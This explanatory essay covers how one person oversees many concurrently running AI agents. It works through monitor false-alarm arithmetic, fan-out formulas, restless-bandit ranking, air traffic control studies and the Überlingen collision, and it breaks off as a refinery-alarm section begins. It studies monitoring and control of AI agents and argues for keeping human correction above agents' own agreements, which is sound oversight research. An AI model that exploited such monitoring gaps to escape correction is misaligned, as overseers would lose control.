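# When one person should intervene in a long-running population of AI agents

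## The overseer's problem and the terms needed to state it

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language, works out steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's databases. Most agents now run on language models, and some keep going for days without new instructions. People have begun to run several at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites usage evidence from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose users hand out tasks to several agents and step in when one needs clarification, review or correction. Human oversight means following what agents do and stepping in when they go wrong. Engineers and psychologists were studying people who watch over many aircraft, alarms or robots long before language models existed.

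Suppose a company gives 100 agents a week to move its billing software to a new database, and makes one employee responsible for them. Some agents write code, some test it, and some write instructions for the others. All of them read and write the same files. On Tuesday morning, one agent writes in a shared file that the old system records prices in dollars, when it records them in cents. By evening, a dozen agents have written code that relies on the note. The tests pass because the agent that wrote them had read the note too.

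That employee is the *overseer*, the one person who is responsible for watching the agents and can stop, correct or redirect them. The agents form a *population*, meaning that they run at the same time and can affect one another. An *intervention* is any act of the overseer that changes what agents do: a message, a correction, a pause, a shutdown, or a *rollback*, which returns agents or shared work to a state from before an error.

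The overseer has to decide which agents to watch, since 100 agents produce far more than anyone can read. The overseer also has to decide when to step in, because the agent that wrote the note may check the old documentation and fix the mistake within the hour, making an intervention unnecessary. Before acting, the overseer has to judge how the effects of an intervention will spread from agent to agent. Correcting the note leaves a dozen pieces of faulty code in place, and any agent still working from the old version may write the mistake back into the file.

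How far a mistake or correction spreads depends on the *communication graph*, the map of which agents read which other agents' output. A *hub* is an agent whose output many others read, and a *cascade* is the spread of an error, opinion or behaviour from agent to agent. Measuring an intervention's effect requires comparing the population with a *baseline run*, in which the same population works without the intervention. Researchers with a simulation can make as many baseline runs as they can pay for, but the employee with the billing software can't repeat the week to see what would have happened without intervening.

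Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, puts the division of attention at the centre of the problem, because nobody can issue commands one by one to programs that never stop running. The person in charge has to choose which programs deserve scrutiny. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Reviewing every action does not solve the problem either, because the agent then loses much of its practical value.

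### Alarms and the attention budget

The usual remedy is a *monitor*, a program (often a language model) that reads agents' actions and flags some of them. Each flag is an *alarm*, a signal that the overseer needs to respond. A *hit* is an alarm for a harmful action, and a *false alarm* is an unwarranted one. A *miss* is a harmful action that raised no alarm or that the overseer let through.

Say the population takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which looks like a good monitor. It produces 9 hits and about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,990). The overseer therefore receives some 109 alarms a day, of which 9, or about 8%, are real. In general, if a share *p* of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *h* of the harmful actions and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

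share of alarms that are real = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The figure is low because harm is rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would produce 900 hits and 90 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms would be real.

An overseer's *attention budget* is the number of items or minutes of review that one person can handle well in a given period. If the budget is 30 reviews a day, 30 alarms drawn at random from the 109 contain 2.5 harmful actions on average. Another 6.5 are among the unreviewed alarms, and one never raised an alarm. The overseer therefore misses three quarters of the harmful actions, even though the monitor flags 90% of them. This is still far better than having no monitor, since 30 actions drawn at random from all 10,000 would include a harmful one only about once in 33 days.

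The table works out what the same 30 reviews buy with other monitors.

| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms a day | Harmful actions found in 30 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1% | 110 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 29 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 16 | 6 |

Perfect detection adds almost nothing, because the overseer already had more alarms than time to review them. Cutting false alarms to a fifth of their number more than triples the number of harmful actions found. The monitor in the last row misses four harmful actions in ten, yet the overseer finds more of them with it than with the monitor with perfect detection, and has 14 reviews to spare. These calculations assume that the thirtieth review is as careful as the first, which is optimistic because reviewers get tired. They also treat all ten harmful actions as equally bad.

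### How many agents one person can run

Researchers in robotics came at the overseer's limits from the other side, by asking how many machines a person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the observation that a robot's performance declines with the time since anyone last attended to it. Its *neglect tolerance* is how long it keeps performing acceptably without human input. *Fan-out* is the number of robots, or agents, that one person can run before some wait unattended and do worse. If an agent works acceptably for a neglect time NT and then needs an interaction time IT to set it right, each cycle lasts NT + IT and occupies the person for IT of it. The number of agents that fit is

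fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

An agent that runs well for 50 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the overseer's attention gives a fan-out of 11. For the overseer to run 100 agents with 5-minute interactions, each agent would have to run for 495 minutes between interactions, a little over eight hours.

The formula describes an overseer who is never idle and an agent that never waits. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected on both counts. They cite earlier studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed markedly worse, and on that limit alone the 11 agents become 7. They also pointed out that an agent in trouble may stand in a queue while the overseer deals with another, or may wait because the overseer has not noticed the trouble at all. They added this waiting time, WT, to the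 formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If the agent above waits 5 minutes on average before help comes, fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

To find out how long such waits are, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions, one with more changes of plan than the other. Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits because the person had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, more than three times as long as the interactions. When they put the measured times into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. It fell by 36% with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted future periods of heavy workload and suggested ways to relieve them, but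 its users became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they overlooked drones that were already in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though the length of the unnoticed waits is harder to dismiss. The capacities are also calculations, as nobody in the experiment supervised more than four drones.

Regaining context also takes time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood split interaction time into checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing and why, solving its problem, and giving the command. They expected the total to grow with the number of robots, because there are more to check and more situations to recall. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure the recall separately and left it in interaction time. In *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues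 (2018) say a person can take up to seven seconds to return to a task after an interruption. Someone who opens the log of an agent that has been rewriting billing code since Monday will probably need much longer.

Neglect time also depends partly on how much the operator trusts the robot. Olsen and Wood measured in advance how long a simulated robot could run alone, and the result was consistently higher than the neglect time they saw in use, partly because people who did not trust the robot gave it shorter tasks. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its operator believes it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could run. In their own model, actual fan-out falls further below the robots' potential as operators' beliefs diverge from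 the robots' abilities.

A more serious difficulty for AI agents appears briefly in Olsen and Goodrich's paper. A robot can approach its target at full speed while driving into a dead end. Its current performance is good, but it will have to come all the way back. Similarly, the agents that treat cents as dollars write code quickly and their tests pass, so their neglect time looks excellent by any measure available to the overseer on Tuesday.

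### Ranking agents by the loss a review averts

Fan-out treats agents as interchangeable. An overseer with 100 agents that differ and only 30 reviews must rank them, and the natural measure is expected loss averted per minute of attention. For each agent, this is the chance that it is going wrong, times the loss if the error goes uncorrected, times the chance that a review would stop it, divided by the minutes the review takes. Here are three of the billing agents, with invented figures.

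| Agent's task | Chance of error | Loss if it stands | Chance a review stops it | Minutes | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving customer records | 2% | $50,000 | 80% | 40 | $20 |
| Writing help pages | 30% | $500 | 90% | 3 | $45 |
| Converting prices | 10% | $6,000 | 90% | 6 | $90 |

The rule puts the price converter first, even though the help-page writer is more likely to be wrong and the agent moving customer records could do far more damage. The rule can choose badly because a half-finished review may be worth nothing. An overseer with exactly 40 minutes averts an expected $800 by checking the agent moving customer records, but only $675 by checking the other two, unless the overseer uses the remaining 31 minutes to check more agents. The problem is smaller when there are many short reviews.

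The table shows a single moment, but agents keep changing while the overseer looks elsewhere. A review that averts $90 a minute now can wait if the agent is idle overnight, because it may avert just as much tomorrow. Mathematicians study this as the *restless bandit* problem, in which a decision-maker can attend to only a few of many projects at a time, and every project changes whether or not it gets attention. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, the original example.) *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the field, which began with a proposal by Peter Whittle in the late 1980s.

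Whittle's idea was to consider each project alone and pay the decision-maker a subsidy λ for every period of leaving it alone. With *a* = 1 for attending and *a* = 0 for leaving alone, and with *r* for the reward that the project yields in its present state, the aim is to maximise the long-run average of

*r*(state, *a*) + λ(1 − *a*).

A high enough subsidy for leaving a project alone makes that better than attending to it. The subsidy at which the two choices are equally good is the project's *Whittle index*. The index makes sense only if raising the subsidy never turns a state that was best left alone into one that needs attention. The overseer then attends to the projects with the highest indices. Suppose an agent will lose an expected $60 in the next hour if ignored and $10 if reviewed, with no effect on later hours. Its index for that hour is $50. If an hour's neglect also leaves the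 agent in a worse state for the afternoon, the index rises by the later loss that a review now would prevent. When all reviews take the same time, Whittle's index is therefore the ranking rule with future losses included.

Whittle's rule is only a rule of thumb, though a good one. A similar index would give the best policy if projects stayed unchanged while ignored. For restless projects, which change even when ignored, Niño-Mora notes that index policies are generally not optimal and that computing the optimum is intractable in general. Whittle conjectured that his rule comes close to the optimum when there are very many projects and attention grows in proportion to their number. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, applied the rule to people who help robots that get stuck on their routes. In simulation, it came near the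 optimum and beat simpler rules, such as looking only one or two steps ahead.

### What changes when agents affect one another

The first assumption in Dahiya and colleagues' model is that the robots evolve independently once the operators are allocated. Whittle's original formulation and the table of three agents above rely on the same assumption. The billing agents violate it because they read one another's notes. The note about dollars might waste an hour of its author's work and a day of work for each of a dozen readers, so a score that counts only the author's loss ranks a hub far too low.

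The overseer can add the readers' losses to the score, but the value of each review then depends on which others the overseer has done. Reviewing the note lowers the chance of error in everything that relies on it, and reviewing one of the readers may reveal an error in the note. As a result, no agent has a score of its own. *Networked Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Mobile Interventions* (2022) takes the strict view that earlier restless-bandit methods do not apply once neighbours' states and rewards are strongly coupled.

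The loss from assuming independence depends on how readily influence spreads. Zhang, Sun and Wang (2025), in *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a health programme on the real contact network of an Indian village, with 202 people, 692 links and invented personal characteristics. A policy that took account of the network kept just over 82% of people in the desired state, compared with 80–81% for Whittle's index, which ignored the network, and under 71% with no intervention. Whittle's index therefore achieved most of the improvement. However, each person had only a 3% chance of influencing each of about seven contacts, or about 0.2 people influenced per person in a round. Influence is much stronger when a dozen agents copy one note in a day, so the village result gives little reassurance that ignoring the network would work as well in that case.

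Agents that never read each other's output still interact if they share an overseer. Wang and colleagues proved that no score computed from each agent's own situation alone always picks the right question for the person to answer next. In their example, agents A, B and C each lack a piece of information, which they can look for in old records or ask the person for. A is the most urgent and has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. B is less urgent and has a 10% chance, and C is the least urgent and has no chance. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total cost of 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, which gives 7.360, compared with 7.650 for answering A first, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free to help C.

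Wang and colleagues propose calculating the extra cost of sharing one person for every pair of agents, which they call the pairwise price of shared attention, and adding these prices to the agents' separate costs. Across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the resulting policy came within 0.07% of the optimum on average. It cost 18–31% less than three standard rules for when an agent should ask. The agents in these cases affect each other only by competing for attention, so the result does not extend to errors that spread.

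### Stepping in too early and too late

An overseer who has found the right agent can still act at the wrong moment. Foster points out that terminating an agent can discard its half-finished plans and what it has learned about the task. Stepping in early may also cut short a correction that the agent was about to make by itself. In some robot groups, a delayed instruction gives a better result than an immediate one, which researchers call neglect benevolence. Every intervention also uses up part of the attention budget, so a needless one on Tuesday morning may leave too little attention for anyone to read the note about dollars.

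Waiting to intervene also does harm. Suppose each agent that has the wrong unit passes it to two others a day, and no agent receives it twice. One mistaken agent on the first day becomes 3 on the second and 81 on the fifth. The overseer could have sent one correction on the first day but now needs a rollback, which discards good work along with the bad.

A simple comparison captures much of the choice. Let stepping in now cost *C*, counting the overseer's time and the work lost. If the overseer waits an hour, the agent corrects itself with probability *s*, and otherwise the repair costs *R*. Waiting is cheaper when

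(1 − *s*)*R* < *C*.

If *C* is $40 and the chance of self-correction is 60%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the later repair would cost less than $100. If three other agents copy the error within the hour and each copy costs another $40 to fix, *R* is $160. The expected cost of waiting is then $64, which is more than *C*, so the overseer should act. *s* is hard to know, and the overseer has to guess it from the agent's record on similar work.

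Some interventions avoid part of the trade-off because they leave the agent running. *Escalation* means passing a decision from an agent or a monitor to the overseer, and an agent that escalates a question can often do other work until the answer comes. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent with nothing else to do may do best to search the records first, while the same agent with other work should ask at once. The agent can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In their worked example, this option lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. By their formula, raising the cost assigned to each answer by one fifth would cancel the saving, so the option could easily be a poor choice for an overseer who is already short of time.

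For acts that nobody can reverse, *R* is the whole loss. If the agent moving customer records is about to delete the only copy, worth $50,000, and a pause costs $40, waiting makes sense only if the overseer is more than 99.9% sure that the agent will stop by itself. Even an accurate alarm can't prevent the loss if it comes after the deletion. Foster therefore argues for limits that take effect before an agent acts, and for tools that tell agents which actions they can undo.

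## Air traffic control: controllers who monitor, and the Überlingen collision

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart in a block of airspace called a sector. The aircraft form a population because each flies independently, but changing the course of one can put it in the path of another. Many times an hour, controllers choose whether to step in or wait, and researchers have measured how controllers are affected when pilots or machines take over part of the work. In 2002, two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen after a controller's late instruction contradicted their collision-avoidance systems.

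### How a controller separates aircraft

De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues describe the steps of the job in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2022), after watching two controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and part of Germany. A controller scans the radar screen and compares flights two at a time, starting with altitude, the easiest test. If the two aircraft are at different altitudes and neither will climb or descend through the other's, the controller moves on. Otherwise, the controller checks whether their tracks converge. If they do, the controller compares speeds to project whether the aircraft will reach the crossing point together. Starting with altitude saves work because twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and altitude alone rules out most of them. Flights heading in opposite directions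 normally use different sets of altitudes, which makes the first test easier still.

When controllers find a likely conflict, they decide whether to act yet. They often "wait and see", because a distant conflict often disappears when the wind changes the timing or an instruction given for another reason moves one of the flights. When they are busy, however, they tend to give an instruction at once so that they don't have to keep checking the conflict.

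The comparison between acting and waiting in the previous section left out the cost of checking. If *W* is the cost of keeping an eye on the problem, waiting is cheaper when

*W* + (1 − *s*)*R* < *C*.

Suppose stepping in costs $40, a later repair costs $80, and the chance of self-correction is 60%. Waiting costs an expected $32 if watching is free. If watching takes $10 of the overseer's time, the expected cost of waiting rises to $42, so stepping in is better.

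Some interventions need more monitoring afterward than others. An aircraft that changes altitude can usually stay at the new one, while an aircraft that turns off its route normally needs another instruction to bring it back. Busy controllers look for solutions that need little follow-up, and they take the first satisfactory one instead of searching for the most efficient.

### How far ahead an alert should look

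Software at Maastricht also looks for conflicts. One alert uses each flight's projected path along its cleared route and appears up to six minutes before two aircraft are due to come too close. Another uses only radar data and appears two minutes before. An airliner covers about eight nautical miles a minute, so small errors in speed, heading or wind make its predicted position less accurate six minutes ahead than two.

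To take invented figures, suppose that aircraft must stay five miles apart, and that an alert appears whenever the predicted distance at the closest point is less than that. The prediction error follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is half a mile for each minute of look-ahead.

| Look-ahead | Chance of an alert if the aircraft would pass 2 miles apart | Chance of an alert if they would pass 8 miles apart |
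|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 6 minutes | 83% | 16% |
| 20 minutes | 38% | 29% |

If 100 pairs pass eight miles apart for every pair that would pass at two, 88% of the two-minute alerts are real but only 5% of the six-minute ones. Designers can recover the misses by widening the margin. An alert at 8.2 miles would catch 98% of the dangerous pairs six minutes ahead, but it would also go off for more than half of the safe ones. (What a flood of false alarms does to the people who receive them is clearest in refineries.)

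Some false alarms come from missing information about an aircraft's clearance rather than from measurement error. De Rooij and colleagues observe that when the two-minute alert appears, controllers have usually begun to deal with the conflict already or consider the alert premature. A typical premature alert concerns an aircraft that is climbing fast towards another but is cleared only to an altitude well below it. The radar shows the climb, and the controller knows where it should stop but still checks that the aircraft levels off. A monitor that reads an AI agent's actions without its plan would raise the same kind of false alarm.

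### Controllers who only monitor

In the 1990s, American planners proposed "Free Flight", under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another. Controllers would watch and step in only if something went wrong. Someone who oversees AI agents is in a similar position. The proposal led to several experiments on whether people can do the job.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) had 18 controllers handle simulated traffic, both as active controllers and as monitors. In the active role they detected conflicts and gave instructions to resolve them, while as monitors they only clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming. The simulated sector averaged 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. The detailed results come from an unsigned digest of the paper, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, where the number of controllers is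 given as 14.

Monitoring did not significantly change how many conflicts the controllers missed, though they missed far more in heavy traffic (65%) than in moderate traffic (15%). Monitors did notice conflicts later, flagging them 197 seconds ahead on average, compared with 251 seconds for active controllers. This delay occurred only in heavy traffic, where monitors were almost two minutes slower. A two-minute delay can make an overseer miss a deadline for correcting a problem, and counting detections alone would not reveal it.

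*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) reported a similar pattern at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Sixteen controllers from 12 centres each worked four half-hour scenarios, two as active controllers and two as monitors. An aircraft entered the sector about every two minutes in light traffic and every minute in heavy traffic. To measure *situation awareness*, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, the researchers rang the controller during the session and asked questions such as which of two aircraft was higher. Everything needed for the answer was on the screen, so the time to answer measured how readily the controller could find the relevant facts, not just memory.

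Controllers who monitored heavy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as in any of the other three conditions. They showed no such delay on questions about the future. After each session, they tried to match aircraft labels to positions on a frozen screen, and they got fewer right when they had been monitoring. Yet after monitoring, they rated their awareness as highly as when they had been in control, and their workload as lower.

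The mismatch is awkward for anyone who decides how many agents to run by how busy or well informed they feel. Feeling less busy and no less aware seems like a reason to take on more agents, but the problem appeared in heavier traffic. A trial with a handful of agents would not reveal it, since neither experiment found slower detection or slower answers in lighter traffic.

The two studies had different results on workload. Metzger and Parasuraman found no significant difference between monitoring and active control. They suggested that active control made monitoring easier, but that the effort of resolving conflicts offset this benefit. Both studies tested people in an unfamiliar role. The FAA's controllers worked in an invented sector, and half an hour is short compared with a shift, let alone a week of billing work. Monitors might become faster with practice or slower from boredom.

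Handing over only some of the aircraft may not avoid the difficulty. In an earlier simulation by de Rooij and colleagues, six controllers could pass individual flights to an automated system, and they seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had passed on, as delegation intends. But when a delegated flight came into conflict with one the controller still directed, the conflict could surprise the controller, who then had to look up the delegated flight again. Someone who closely directs half of the billing agents and leaves the rest alone can expect trouble where the work of the two groups meets.

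### When a machine finds the conflict

Another way to divide the job is to let software find problems and leave the person to solve them. NASA tested this in May 2015 with eight retired controllers. In one arrangement, they watched the radar, found conflicts and resolved them, as controllers do now. In the other, the screen showed no traffic until software detected a conflict, then showed all the aircraft with the conflicting pair highlighted, and went blank again once the controller resolved the conflict. The second arrangement resembles the position of an overseer who sees nothing of the agents until a monitor raises an alarm, though NASA's researchers never meant it as a design for real air traffic control.

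The researchers published two analyses. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) combined runs of 20 and 60 minutes. Controllers issued an instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, compared with 49% when the software had found it. In heavier traffic, the figures were 64% and 51%. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues) covered the 60-minute runs alone, where the difference was only 53% to 51%. The average time in those runs was shorter when the software had found the conflict, at 45 seconds against 68, but with eight people this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

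| 60-minute runs | Controller finds conflicts | Software finds conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction within 30 seconds | 53% | 51% |
| Average time to instruction | 68 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Workload (1–6), normal traffic | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Workload (1–6), heavier traffic | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Time to answer a question about the traffic | 6.1 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

De Rooij and colleagues cite this work as showing that automated detection reduces situation awareness and leads to less efficient solutions. The evidence for reduced awareness is weak. Controllers who relied on the software answered about a second more slowly, but the share of correct answers did not differ significantly. The response times are also hard to compare. The clock started when the software detected a conflict, but when controllers detected conflicts themselves, it started only when they pressed a key, which they may have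 done late. The sudden reappearance of all the traffic also left labels overlapping, and controllers may have lost time sorting them out.

How the controllers worked is more informative than the averages. With the software, they dealt with most conflicts soon after they appeared and left very few until the last 200 seconds, a pattern Mercer and colleagues call "see and fix". When controllers detected conflicts themselves, they left many until later, and screen recordings showed that they sometimes delayed an instruction to fit it into a larger plan for the sector. The blank screen also encouraged quick fixes, because a controller who turned an aircraft could no longer see when to turn it back without switching the display on by hand, which some found cumbersome. An overseer who sees agents only through alarms may therefore respond quickly to each alarm but still handle the whole population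 less well.

### The Überlingen collision

Shortly after 11:30 p.m. local time on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. Controllers in Zurich managed that part of German airspace on Germany's behalf. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) and are in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind local time.

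Two controllers were on duty in Zurich. At about 21:15 one of them went to rest, which managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. The other took charge of the whole airspace, with an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. Technicians had meanwhile begun work on the computer systems. They put the radar display into a reduced mode, which disabled the visual conflict alert, and switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The backup telephone had a fault. A memorandum mentioned the reduced mode, but it did not state that the visual alert would be missing or mention the telephones. Both controllers later said they had not known of the written instructions.

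A delayed Airbus then approached the nearby airport of Friedrichshafen. To guide it, the controller had to use a second screen and radio frequency at the next workstation, rolling a chair between the two workstations. Seven attempts to telephone the airport failed. In these last minutes the controller was responsible for only three aircraft, far fewer than the 17 in Metzger and Parasuraman's heavy traffic. A fan-out calculated from normal interaction times would have put three aircraft well within one person's capacity, but it would not have accounted for a broken telephone that prolonged a simple task while the other two aircraft converged.

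Both of those aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works without help from the ground by exchanging signals with equipment on other aircraft. At high altitude, it warns the crew of nearby traffic when the closest approach is 48 seconds away. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken command to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

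| Time | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | 321 | The Tupolev's crew call Zurich. They are at 36,000 feet, the same altitude as the Boeing. |
| 21:33:24 | 128 | A conflict alert appears at the control centre in Karlsruhe, Germany. |
| 21:33:36 | 116 | Karlsruhe's controllers begin trying to telephone Zurich. Eleven attempts fail. |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
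| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot starts to descend, and the Boeing's pilot does the same two seconds later. |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich. Nobody hears it. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
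| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio. The controller does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One pilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:02, the pilot at the controls pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated the instruction to descend, probably because nobody had acknowledged it the first time. By 21:35:05 the pilot was pushing the nose down again. Flight International reported that the controller also told the crew to look for the other aircraft to their right, at two o'clock, when it was to their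 left, at about ten o'clock.

The controller gave the first instruction too late to maintain the required separation. At their planned speeds, and crossing at right angles, the aircraft were closing at about 11 nautical miles a minute, and they were about eight miles apart when the controller began to speak. With the radar in its reduced mode, the rules required seven miles, and the aircraft would be closer than that within five seconds. The message took almost eight seconds, and a descent of 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes another 40. To separate the aircraft vertically by 1,000 feet before they came within seven miles of each other, the controller would have had to start speaking about 86 seconds before the collision, instead of about 43.

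The alert in Karlsruhe came 42 seconds before even that deadline. The controllers there saw the danger in time but could not reach the one person with authority over the two aircraft. Their rules required them to coordinate with that person before acting outside their own area. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but because of those rules they did not consider it, and the alert led to no intervention.

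Zurich's missing visual alert would probably have come even earlier. It was set to appear two minutes before two aircraft came within 6.5 miles of each other, which at these speeds is about two and a half minutes before the collision. The audible alert still worked, but it sounded only once the aircraft were within that distance. The controller did not know that the visual alert was off, so its absence seemed to mean that no aircraft were about to come too close. An overseer whose monitor has stopped working would face the same problem unless something else showed that the monitor was down.

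Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet at the same time. If only one had descended, they would have been well apart. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The simulation is close to a baseline run without the controller's instruction, which is seldom available for a real accident. It shows that by 21:34:56 the instruction was unnecessary as well as late.

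### The rule on precedence

The BFU judged that the international rules on TCAS before the accident were incomplete and partly contradictory. On 1 October 2002, while still investigating, it recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel, require pilots to follow TCAS advisories. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) summarises the recommendation as including cases in which a controller has said something different. ICAO now gives advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website written by a pilot.

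The rule exists because a contrary instruction can only make things worse once both crews have an advisory that they would otherwise follow. For example, two aircraft that meet at the same altitude are safe if one climbs and the other descends, and the advisories ensure this as long as both crews comply. A controller who can't see the advisories may tell one crew to go in the direction its advisory already gives, which adds nothing. If the controller chooses the other direction and the crew obeys, both aircraft climb or both descend.

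It is especially dangerous for two crews to follow different rules. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's followed the controller, and each choice would have been safe if the other crew had followed the same source. A controller's instructions can replace TCAS advisories only if they reach both crews and are compatible, and at Überlingen the controller instructed only one crew.

There is still an argument for keeping the controller involved. Airliners carry only one TCAS unit, and the rules allowed an aircraft to fly for up to ten days with it out of order. If one aircraft has no working system, or its crew ignores the advisory, a controller's instruction may be the best remaining protection. The controller therefore needs to know whether the aircraft are already coordinating through TCAS. TCAS had a function for sending advisories to controllers' screens, but nobody had activated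 it, and the BFU later recommended such a link. Eurocontrol's specialists also tested a modification, in development before the accident, that makes TCAS less dependent on every crew's compliance by reversing one crew's advisory when the other crew does not follow its own. In their simulation, it would have separated the two aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed advisory.

### Late instructions to AI agents

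The same failure could happen among the billing agents. Suppose two of them agree that at noon one will switch customers' payments to the new database and the other will shut down the old one. At 11:58 the overseer sees a problem in the new database and tells the first agent to stay with the old one. The second agent gets no message and shuts down the old database on time, so no payments go through. The instruction made sense for the first agent, but it failed because it changed only half of a joint plan.

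Giving the agents' own plan precedence over human instructions fits much less well. TCAS only determines whether an aircraft should climb or descend over the next half minute, and Eurocontrol could check its output by simulation. Agents built on language models can coordinate about anything, and they may all make the same mistake. If a dozen agents have agreed to treat cents as dollars, the overseer needs to correct that agreement, and a rule that put it above human instructions would prevent the correction. Such a rule makes sense only for a mechanism with a narrow purpose that people have tested separately, such as a lock that stops two agents from writing to the same file at once.

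An overseer of software can often pause both agents, find out what they have agreed and then send each a correction, whereas a controller can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. The 43 seconds available over Überlingen were too few to prevent the collision, but they would be plenty for a pause that takes effect at once. The pause has to cover every agent in the plan, because pausing only the one that moves the payments would leave the other free to shut down the old database.

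Knowing who is involved in the plan is harder with agents than with aircraft. Radar showed both aircraft on one screen, but agents' commitments may be scattered through messages and shared files, and a population of 100 can hold many overlapping agreements. An overseer who wants to stop the noon switch needs a current record of which agents depend on it, much as the controller needed to see the advisories. Aircraft crews also follow set procedures that fix the order of whom to obey. If agents have a written rule about which instructions come first, the overseer should test whether they follow it when a colleague's message and a human correction arrive seconds apart.

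## Refinery alarms: the Milford Haven explosion and the limits set on alarm rates

At Überlingen, the alarm that could have warned the controller in time was off. Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, by contrast, received alarms for five hours in July 1994 but did not stop the fault that led to an explosion. A refinery's units heat, split and treat oil, and pipes carry the output of one unit to the next, so a disturbance in one soon reaches others. Operators follow thousands of measurements from a control room, where a computer raises an alarm whenever a measurement crosses its limit.

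### The Milford Haven explosion

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident and summarises it in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. On the morning of Sunday 24 July, lightning started a fire that forced the crude distillation unit to shut down. The storm also disturbed several other units. By the end of the morning, the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was the only unit of the cracking plant still running.

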